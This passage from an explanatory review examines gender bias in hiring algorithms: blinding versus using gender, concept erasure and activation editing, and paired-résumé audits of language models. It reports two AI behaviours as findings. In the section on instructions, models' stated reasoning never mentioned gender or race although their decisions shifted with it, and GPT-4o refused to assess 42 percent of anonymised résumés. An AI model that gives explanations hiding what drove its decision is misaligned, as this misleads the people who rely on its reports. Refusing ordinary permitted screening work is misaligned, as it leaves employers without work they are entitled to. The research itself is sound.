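The women are better on average, but the model without gender ranks them below the men. If the employer interviews only people with a prediction of at least 5, it will see 90 men and 60 women, and turn away 40 women who would have done as well as anyone it interviewed. With gender in the model, it would see 90 men and all 100 women.

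In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a general argument against hiding traits like gender from a model, using race as their example. They call the intuition for hiding such traits misleading and potentially harmful, and show in a college admissions example that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how the employer or college uses the predictions, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but not how the developer builds them.

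This argument is most convincing when the label is accurate, as in the career-break example. In the example of the raters who gave men a bonus, putting gender back into the model would restore the whole 1-point gap. Kleinberg and colleagues' approach could still cancel the bonus by setting the cut-off 1 point higher for men, but only if the employer knew that the point was a bonus. An employer that put gender into the model without changing the cut-offs would do more harm than one that deleted gender.

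### Training with gender, then holding it constant

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to keep a protected attribute such as gender from influencing anyone's score without letting proxies stand in for it. For a linear model, the developer trains on all the features, including gender, and then gives every applicant the same value for gender when scoring them, such as the average in the training data.

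In the rugby example, training with gender assigns the whole bonus to the gender weight and none of it to "rugby". Scoring everyone as "half a man" then adds 0.5 points to every total, which affects nobody's rank:

| Design | Weight on gender | Weight on "rugby" | Gap from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender left in | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gender deleted | none | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Trained with gender, constant at scoring | 1, same value for everyone | 0 | 0 |

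The approach also lets the employer keep features that are useful in themselves but correlate with gender. Pope and Sydnor report that it can eliminate proxy effects without losing predictive accuracy compared with banning the contentious variables outright. They illustrated it with data from a US program for people claiming unemployment benefits, not with hiring records. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest, as one possible remedy for proxy discrimination, a similar rule requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables".

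The main difficulty is deciding what the weight on gender means. Suppose a model scores men 1 point higher than women with the same recorded features. The whole gap may be bias, or 0.4 points may be bias and 0.6 a real difference in a qualification the records omit, such as experience with a particular machine. Holding gender constant removes the full point either way, but in the second case it underrates the average man by 0.6 points relative to the average woman.

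Neutralizing gender can also leave men with an advantage from past decisions. If managers gave large projects mostly to men and the model rewards "led a large project", the advantage is in the weight on projects, not the weight on gender, so neutralizing gender doesn't remove it. Whether it should stay depends on whether leading such projects makes someone better at the new job, and on whether the employer thinks it fair to reward an opportunity that it gave mostly to men.

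More statistical analysis won't settle this. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal explanations, which may call for different judgments about fairness, can produce exactly the same joint pattern of outcomes, predictions and group membership, so no test based on that pattern alone can tell them apart. *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, which proposes its own way of making models impartial, describes the literature as at an impasse over which differences are explainable and which are discrimination. It argues that people must choose the sensitive characteristics outside the model, and that the statistician's task is then to ensure impartiality with respect to them.

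The method is also least reliable when the other features predict gender almost perfectly, which is when it is most needed. Training can then barely distinguish the effect of gender from the effects of the proxies. The variance of the estimated gender weight grows in proportion to $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in gender that the other features explain. With the thousand words in the table above, that factor is about 14.5, so the margin of error is nearly four times as wide as it would be without proxies. Shrinkage also tends to spread one large weight over many correlated features, which puts some of the bonus back on the proxies.

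Neutralizing gender also works poorly for features that mean different things for men and women. If a career break lowers the prediction by 2 points for men and not at all for women, no value of gender is neutral. Scoring everyone as a man penalizes women for career breaks, which are a warning sign only for men, and scoring everyone as a woman ignores that warning sign. Averaging the two scores gives every applicant with a break a prediction of 4.0, which is lower than the 4.6 that women with a break got from the model that never used gender.

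Finally, the employer needs to know the gender of the people in its records. At pymetrics, that information was missing for about half of applicants.

### Equal outcomes without using gender at scoring

Pope and Sydnor try to remove the influence of gender on the score. Other researchers go further and try to equalize men's and women's selection rates with a model that doesn't receive gender when it scores applicants. Their methods use gender during training to compare the two rates and adjust the model's weights until the gap closes. Lipton and colleagues, who wrote their paper in response to these methods, call them disparate learning processes. A model that doesn't receive gender as an input can raise women's selection rate only by favoring applicants whose other characteristics are more common among women.

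They demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated applicants. The simulated employer had hired on work experience alone, but women averaged 5 years and men 11, so it had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring and longer among women. One of these methods made the hiring rates nearly equal by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with less experience.

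No employer would knowingly enter hair length into a model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's program at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejected. The remaining features were weak predictors of gender. Given one man and one woman, a model using those features would have correctly identified the woman 59 percent of the time. Even so, when the researchers applied the method to the half of the data they had held back, it changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose other features resembled men's.

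Lipton and colleagues instead defend using gender openly, by ranking men and women separately and setting a cut-off for each. They prove that this gives the most accurate decisions possible for any required level of equality in selection rates. It also keeps the order within each gender, so no woman loses her place to a woman with a lower score. In the admissions data, the ordinary model had an impact ratio of 0.71. The method that does not use gender to score applicants could raise it to at most 0.78. Separate cut-offs gave about the same ratio at the same accuracy, and could reach a ratio close to 1 with a loss of less than 1 percent in accuracy.

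The difference was larger in a standard data set of 32,561 people, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. The ratio of women's to men's positive predictions was 0.31 with the ordinary model. The method that hid gender at scoring lowered it to 0.29, slightly widening the gap, while separate cut-offs raised it to 0.53 at the same accuracy.

In the proof, accuracy means agreement with the labels, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that learning from tainted labels remains an open problem. Still, separate cut-offs for men and women are fairly robust to one common kind of bias. If managers marked every woman down by the same amount, the women are still ranked correctly among themselves, and a lower cut-off for women selects the right ones. This fails if the managers were harsher on some women than on others, such as mothers.

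*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) builds on this criticism and warns that such methods may worsen the injustices they are meant to address once people respond to incentives. In the hair example, one worry is that women would have a reason to conform to a stereotype to get the job. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Pope and Sydnor's method, which doesn't aim for equal selection rates and so doesn't need to reward long hair.

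### Blindness as a principle

People who defend blindness can argue that applicants with the same record have a right to the same treatment, even if outcomes are unequal. In the career-break example, the men who took a break averaged 3, but some of them would have performed at 5. A model that uses gender scores such a man 2 points below a woman with an identical résumé, only because of how other men performed. Judging someone by a group average in this way is what many people mean by discrimination. The same objection applies to separate cut-offs, since a rejected man could show that he would have passed as a woman.

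Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, find a strict form of this principle in US court decisions, especially on university admissions. The courts have moved toward anticlassification, the view that institutions should not sort people by protected attributes at all. They demand "individualized consideration" and reject numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. Ho and Xiang conclude that this line of cases is fundamentally incompatible with approaches that use protected attributes to make algorithms fairer. (US law also restricts how employers may use gender.)

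A ban on using gender is also much easier to enforce than a rule that allows it only for correcting a model, since outsiders would have to trust that the employer uses it for nothing else. But a ban doesn't stop an employer that wants to discriminate, because the employer can use proxies for gender instead. Lipton and colleagues add that methods that hide gender only when scoring applicants give developers a reason to collect features that predict gender and little else.

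If equal treatment means that a model is blind to gender, deleting the gender column may not achieve it. When the other features identify most women with 98 percent confidence, the model can treat men and women almost as differently as before. Applying the principle consistently would require that the remaining features reveal nothing about gender, which would mean removing most of the résumé.

Dwork and colleagues accept the idea that similar people deserve similar treatment but reject blindness as the way to get there. They ask for an explicit measure $d(x, y)$ of how different two people are with respect to the task, running from 0 for equivalent people to 1 for very different ones. If $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which a system assigns person $x$ to each outcome, the system is fair when

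$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

for every pair, where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If $d$ is 0.1 for two applicants, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The measure may take gender into account, so it could treat a woman back from parental leave as equivalent to a man who never left work. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to challenge, and they concede that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. Comparing people from different groups may take human judgment that no data set supplies.

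The two sides therefore disagree about when two records count as the same. Defenders of gender-blind models treat a year away from work as the same fact on every résumé, while Dwork and colleagues consider what that year indicates about each person's ability to do the job. Pope and Sydnor's method partly satisfies both views. Nobody's own gender changes their score, but the employer must still collect gender and use it to train the model.

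## Experiments that removed gender from résumés and models

Researchers have removed gender in several ways, from deleting names and pronouns to editing the numbers inside a language model. Their experiments measure whether a program can still infer a person's gender from what remains, and whether the model's decisions still differ between men and women. If the remaining data contain no information about gender, selection rates for men and women can differ only by chance. But equal selection rates don't show that the information is gone, because a model may not use it.

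### Names and pronouns

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues gathered 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each began by stating the person's occupation. The researchers removed that first sentence and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest, as software would have to do if a recruiter searched the web for candidates. The occupation labels are usually correct, which is an advantage for research, although predicting someone's occupation is not the same as deciding whether to hire them.

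They measured the true positive rate, which is the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly assigns to it. With names and pronouns left in, a simple model based on which words appeared recognized 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data, but a smaller share of those the model recognized:

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.710} \approx 11.6\%$$

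A recruiter who relied on this model would therefore see a pool of surgeons even more male than the profession. If the surgeons the model recognized became the pool for a second search with the same error rates, women's share would fall to about 9 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated searches and let the gap widen as women's share fell, which speeds up the decline.

Surgeons were no exception. Across the 28 occupations, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates closely followed women's share of the occupation. The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", and trained the models again. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but some remained very large, and they still followed the gender balance of the occupation:

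| Model | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Words present or absent | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

(The correlations describe how regularly the gap follows women's share, not how large the gap is, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.74 doesn't mean that 13 percent of the gap went away.)

Models could also still infer gender from the stripped biographies. The researchers trained new models to do this using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The best was right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural network that predicted occupations gave "women" more weight once the pronouns were gone. The network also gave the word some weight in occupations with little or no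 gap, so relying on a gendered word did not always produce unequal results.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the models before deleting the gender indicators. They removed the first names and swapped the pronouns in each biography, which changed between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predictions, depending on the model. After the deletion, the two versions of a biography would be identical, so the same test would find no bias. The remaining gaps come from differences between real men's and women's biographies. Some of these differences may reflect different specialties within an occupation, which the experiment can't separate from differences in how people write.

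### Real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's stated gender and whether the firm called them back. To stop a classifier from simply exploiting the different jobs that men and women hold, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, experience and degrees. They then removed more and more from the résumés. The last column below gives the chance that a classifier, shown one random man's résumé and one random woman's, can tell which is which:

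| Removed so far | Classifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 85% |
| Names, emails and web addresses | Word counts | 78% |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 75% |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 75% |
| The same | Large neural network | 82% |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing terms | Large neural network | 78% |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Large neural network | 72% |
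| Also the 20,000 most revealing terms | Large neural network | 64% |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Large neural network | 54% |

Switching to a better classifier undid most of the benefit of removing names, gendered words and hobbies. Its strongest indicators of women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley", and its strongest indicators of men included "forklift", "sergeant" and "eagle" (presumably from Eagle Scout). Amazon's tool reportedly favored the verbs "executed" and "captured", but neither was among the 20 verbs most indicative of men, so an employer can't rely on another company's list of suspect words.

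Parasurama and Sedoc also tested how removing terms affected screening by training a model to predict callbacks and running it on the same stripped résumés. Its performance didn't decline until the gender classifier's had fallen to about 70 percent, but it was useless by the time gender was nearly unrecoverable. An employer could apparently remove around 10,000 terms without making screening worse, but not many more.

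Both sides of that trade-off are uncertain because the researchers did not retrain either model after removing the revealing terms. A retrained gender classifier could probably use some of the remaining words to predict gender. A retrained screening model might likewise use other signs of skill, so heavy deletion may reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests.

Parasurama and Sedoc conclude that a screening algorithm will pass on bias in its training data even when the résumés are anonymous. They infer this from how well gender can be recovered, and did not compare the screening model's recommendations for men and women. The theory of proxies gives a rough estimate of how much bias would remain. If the classifier's scores for men and women follow bell curves with the same spread, 82 percent corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.30, and 72 percent to about 0.15. A screening model that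 used the clues as well as the classifier does would keep about 30 percent of a bonus for men once names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, and about 15 percent once 10,000 further terms were removed.

### Debiased word vectors

Deleting words also discards whatever else they convey, so other researchers have kept the words and tried to remove gender from the numbers that represent them. Language software commonly represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a word vector, which it learns from large amounts of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors.

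In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published an influential method for removing gender from these vectors. It measures how far each word lies along the direction from "she" to "he", then sets that distance to zero for every word except inherently gendered ones such as "mother". Afterwards "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information survives this treatment. They took the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean, and had a program sort the treated vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean of 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before treatment. "Nurse" had moved away from "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had moved with it.

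They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly guessed the original lean of 88.9 percent of them. A second method builds word vectors from scratch and tries to confine gender to one number that can be dropped. It did worse, as the classifier could still identify the lean of 96.5 percent of the words.

Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favor men from such stereotyped groups of words while appearing not to use gender. They tested only whether gender could be recovered, not whether it affected any decisions. On real résumés, the treatment barely hid gender. When Parasurama and Sedoc used Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors, their classifier's success at telling men from women fell from 68 to 67 percent.

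### Training against an adversary

A developer can also train a model to defeat an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the model's internal numbers. Wang and colleagues used this method to reduce amplification in their image experiments.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much gender information adversarial training removes. They trained a network to detect whether a tweet was addressed to another user, a task with no inherent link to gender, using equal numbers of tweets by men and women. Without an adversary, a classifier could recover the author's gender from the network's internal numbers 60.1 percent of the time. With one, the adversary's success rate fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, so the gender information appeared to have been completely removed.

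The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It predicted gender correctly 58.5 percent of the time, barely less than before. The network had learned to hide gender only from the adversary it was trained against. Using larger adversaries or several at once helped somewhat, but didn't remove all the gender information. An adversary's failure to predict gender is therefore very little evidence that the information is gone, and training a new classifier afterwards is the useful test.

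Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether a classifier could recover gender. They proved that if no classifier could do so in their balanced setup, decisions would satisfy several standard definitions of fairness, including equal selection rates. They did not measure how much decisions differed by gender when some gender information leaked through.

### Linear concept erasure, step by step

Concept erasure edits a model's internal numbers without retraining the whole model. The linear version uses averages. Suppose a model represents each résumé by two numbers, though real models use hundreds or thousands. Women's résumés average (1, 2) and men's average (4, 6).

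1. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the gender direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.
2. Measure how far each average lies along that direction. For women this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and for men it is 7.2. The midpoint is $b = 4.7$.
3. Move every résumé $v$ along the gender direction until it reaches the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

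A résumé at (5, 5) lies 7 units along the direction, so it moves back by 2.3 units, to about (3.6, 3.2). Both group averages end up at (2.5, 4).

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if each feature has the same average for men and women, no linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as in the softball example, can predict gender better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can. The method rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the gender direction, and then reverses the rescaling. This makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data.

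In the earlier *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what was left. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single removal, based on the average vector for each gender, hides gender about as well and disturbs the other relationships between words less.

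The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A small neural network still recovered gender 85 percent of the time from the vectors Ravfogel and colleagues had treated, although another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. Equal average scores for men and women don't guarantee equal selection rates either. If men's scores are more spread out than women's, a larger share of men will pass a high cut-off.

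Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how erasure affected decisions, using the biographies from *Bias in Bios* with names and pronouns left in. With representations from BERT, an early language model, the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose slightly. With averaged word vectors, the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell to 0.43, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns. Erasure therefore reduced bias more than deleting words did, but roughly half of the gap remained.

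### Why erasure has to give something up

Erasure runs into a difficulty whenever the outcome and gender are linked in the data, as they are in most hiring records. Suppose 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in a record have the positive label. A linear score averages $a$ for people with that label and $b$ for everyone else, regardless of gender. The averages for men and women then differ by

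$$(0.6a + 0.4b) - (0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.2\,(a - b).$$

Erasure forces this difference to zero. Setting $a$ equal to $b$ does this, but then the score no longer predicts the label. If $a$ and $b$ differ, men and women with the same label must get different scores on average. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, women would have to score 0.2 points higher than men with the same label.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and confirmed it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, though not on résumés. After standard erasure, the supposedly hidden attribute was still detectable among people with the same outcome. They proposed removing only the differences within each outcome group, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to standard erasure.

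The new method improves hiring if the labels are accurate, because it avoids scoring equally good men and women differently. But if the labels are biased, the method is designed to preserve the same link between gender and outcome that the employer wants to remove.

### Editing language models that screen applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this kind of editing to general-purpose language models acting as résumé screeners. They gave the models about 110 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to indicate a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

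These instructions seemed to work when the prompt was short and simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, gaps appeared in favor of women and Black candidates, the opposite of the bias reported at Amazon.

To remove them, Karvonen and Marks averaged each model's internal numbers over a separate set of artificial texts about men and about women, and did the same for race. They then moved the numbers to the midpoint, as in step 3 above, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text it read. This requires access to a model's internals, so they did it only on four models with downloadable weights. The table shows women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions:

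| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after editing | Change on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

The gaps by race were larger, and editing worked better on them. Mistral's racial gap fell from 11.6 points to less than one. In a second scenario, with details from General Motors and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, no model had an average gender gap of more than about one point after editing.

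Some failures are not visible in the table's averages because gaps in favor of women and gaps in favor of men partly cancel out. With one of the four instructions, editing Gemma-3 12B increased its gap in favor of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, a gap of 0.5 points in favor of women became 3.2 points in favor of men. Some of this is probably chance, given so few résumés, but an employer would normally use one instruction, not average four.

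Editing also affected how many people the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate with Meta's details rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent, and Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But the edit must have altered something else in Gemma-3 12B, because its new overall rate was higher than its old rates for women, men, Black candidates and white candidates.

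### Why instructions were not enough

An instruction to ignore gender leaves the name and pronouns visible to the model, and a developer can test the instruction in only a few of the situations in which employers will use it. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups, but the gaps still appeared. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

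The results became even harder to predict when the researchers asked commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding and told them to be highly selective. When the prompt also included a reminder that discrimination is illegal, GPT-4o accepted 34.7 percent of the women and 21.6 percent of the men, an impact ratio of 0.62 for men. The written explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

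Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar result in Japanese. Five language models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names, and résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender lowered the gap to 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. They tested only one wording of this instruction, so a better one may exist.

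Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily removed the difference, because the two versions differed only in the name. The result confirms that the models were reacting to names, but it doesn't show that they would treat anonymous résumés from real men and women equally. The gaps that remained in the stripped biographies are a reason to doubt that they would. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42 percent of the résumés with the placeholder.

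The same limit applies to the model editing. Karvonen and Marks showed that it mostly equalizes decisions about identical résumés, but they did not test whether a new classifier could still recover gender from the edited numbers. They found that the edit also reduced racial gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is encouraging because the edit was based on names but still worked on a proxy. They did not run a matching test for gender, such as one using a women's college.

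### Anonymous applications judged by people

Employers hid gender from human judges long before anyone hid it from software. Orchestras hold auditions behind a curtain, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that they often add a carpet or ask candidates to take off their shoes, because footsteps can reveal gender. A résumé contains thousands of faint clues to gender, compared with only a few in an audition behind a curtain. A person can't combine them all as a trained model can, so removing the name may hide more from a recruiter than from software.

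Trials of anonymous job applications have had mixed results. In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, Åslund and Skans (2012) compared parts of Gothenburg's city administration that had adopted anonymous applications with parts that had not. Anonymity raised the chances of an interview for women and for applicants of non-Western origin. Women also became more likely to get a job offer, but applicants of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because interviewers could see who they were.

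France's public employment service randomly sent firms either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous. They offer two explanations. Firms that volunteered for the experiment may already have treated minority candidates favorably. Recruiters who could see that a candidate belonged to a minority may also have made allowances for weak points on the résumé, such as a gap in employment, and anonymity prevented this.

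The second explanation is the human version of the career-break example, in which a model without gender data marked women down for parental leave. But the French finding concerns minority candidates, so it is only indirect evidence about women. It also comes from firms that volunteered. A law requiring anonymous applications would also cover firms that would not have volunteered, including those most likely to discriminate, and its effects on those firms could be closer to the effects seen in Gothenburg.

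## Paired-résumé audits of language models

Karvonen and Marks tested their edits by giving language models the same résumé under men's and women's names. Economists used this kind of test on human employers long before anyone used it on software. Researchers have now run it on dozens of language models, and the results seem to conflict. Some models favor women, some favor men and some show no gap.

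A general-purpose language model learns from a vast collection of text, not from the employer's own records as Amazon's tool did. Its developer then adjusts it in post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A gender gap in its decisions could come from either stage of training.

### How a paired audit works

The best-known audit of human employers is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a name typical of Black or white Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5 percent rate for those with Black names.

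In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger résumé audit than earlier ones, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. Gao and colleagues estimated the audit's racial gap at 1.6 percentage points among comparable jobs at the same employer.

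Language models are easier to audit than employers. A researcher can show a model the same application twice, changing only the name, and can set the model to choose its most likely answer each time. Pairs in which both candidates get the same decision cancel out, so the gap depends only on the others:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{pairs where only the man advances} - \text{pairs where only the woman advances}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

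Pairing the résumés makes the test very sensitive. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 percentage points in women's favor. The decisions differed in only 1,085 of 48,048 pairs, so the margin of error was about 0.16 points, after allowing for several pairs coming from the same job advert. If the researchers had compared 48,048 men with 48,048 unrelated women, the margin would have been about 0.63 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance.

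Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* describes how Prasanna Tambe and colleagues first calculated impact ratios for language models. The ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The team then switched to a paired design, changing only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts.

A name can also suggest age, social class or ethnicity, so a test with one male and one female name might measure something other than gender. Researchers reduce this risk by using many names. In the Japanese experiment described earlier, Hoffstedde and colleagues ran each résumé through the models under twelve male and twelve female names.

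### One model that favored men, ten that favored women

Gao and colleagues collected 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, from a similar mix of companies to the one Kline, Rose and Walters had used. They invented four candidate profiles for nearly every advert. They presented each profile under a man's and a woman's name, once with names typical of Black Americans and once with names typical of white Americans, which gave 48,048 pairs. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

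Thirteen models completed the gender test. These eight cover the range of results:

| Model | Released | Share advanced | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | −1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | +1.85 |
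| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 35% | 3,097 | 3,503 | +0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 499 | 586 | +0.18 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored men. Ten of the others favored women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. (Gemma's gap stops being significant after a correction for testing so many models.)

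How much a gap matters depends on how many applicants the model advances. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, an impact ratio for men of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92 percent of men and 90 percent of women, an impact ratio for women of 0.98. It would easily pass the four-fifths rule, although it rejected about a quarter more women than men.

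The difference between the two rates also understates how often the name mattered. Switching the gender of the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 6,600 pairs, about one in seven, but most of those changes canceled out. Gemini-2.5-flash had almost no overall gap, yet its decision changed in about one pair in thirteen. Some of these changes are probably reactions to particular names. Others could come from stereotypes that help men in some jobs and women in others, but Gao and colleagues did not break the results down by occupation.

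They describe the pattern as a reversal in the direction of bias between model generations. There is strong evidence that later models mostly favor women, at least for this prompt and these jobs, but only weak evidence that earlier models favored men, because the test included just one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model advanced nine in ten applicants, so it was hardly screening them.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 percent of candidates in the researchers' test of racial bias but 45 percent in their gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and kinds of profile. Different names are unlikely to explain such a large change, so something else may have differed between the two runs. This matters less for the gender gap, because both members of a pair came from the same test, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one model's figures.

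### Audits with different answers

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two suitable résumés, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither gender benefited from having the better résumé. All 22 models chose women more often. When the models rated the résumés one at a time, the gap was negligible.

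An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. They too report higher scores for women than for similar men. Their models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes it less likely that 2023 models as a group favored men. The results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because An and colleagues asked for a score rather than a yes or no, or because the two studies used different résumés and jobs.

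An experiment with 332,044 job adverts found the opposite. Researchers asked open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each job. Most of the models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found both patterns in a single model. They generated more than 14,000 résumés to represent the Mexican labor market, then changed only the name and stated gender. Women's résumés for traditionally male jobs, such as truck driver, got higher scores when presented as men's, and men's résumés for nursing or primary school teaching got higher scores when presented as women's.

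### The Bocconi experiment

The most informative audit so far is *Automating inequality?*, which a team at Bocconi University published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on November 16, 2026. It examined how language models write résumés as well as how they score them. Many applicants now ask a language model to write their résumé, and the employer may then use another to evaluate it.

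The researchers had registered the experiment two and a half years earlier. The registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists three versions of the request for a résumé: one for a woman, one for a man, and one that doesn't mention gender. Registering a plan makes it harder to pick a favorable comparison after seeing the results. But the detailed analysis plan is not public, and none of the six models in the final experiment existed when the team registered the experiment.

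Those models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian security site SecurityLab. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labor market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender and kept the other conditions the same, then asked the models to score the candidates and suggest a salary.

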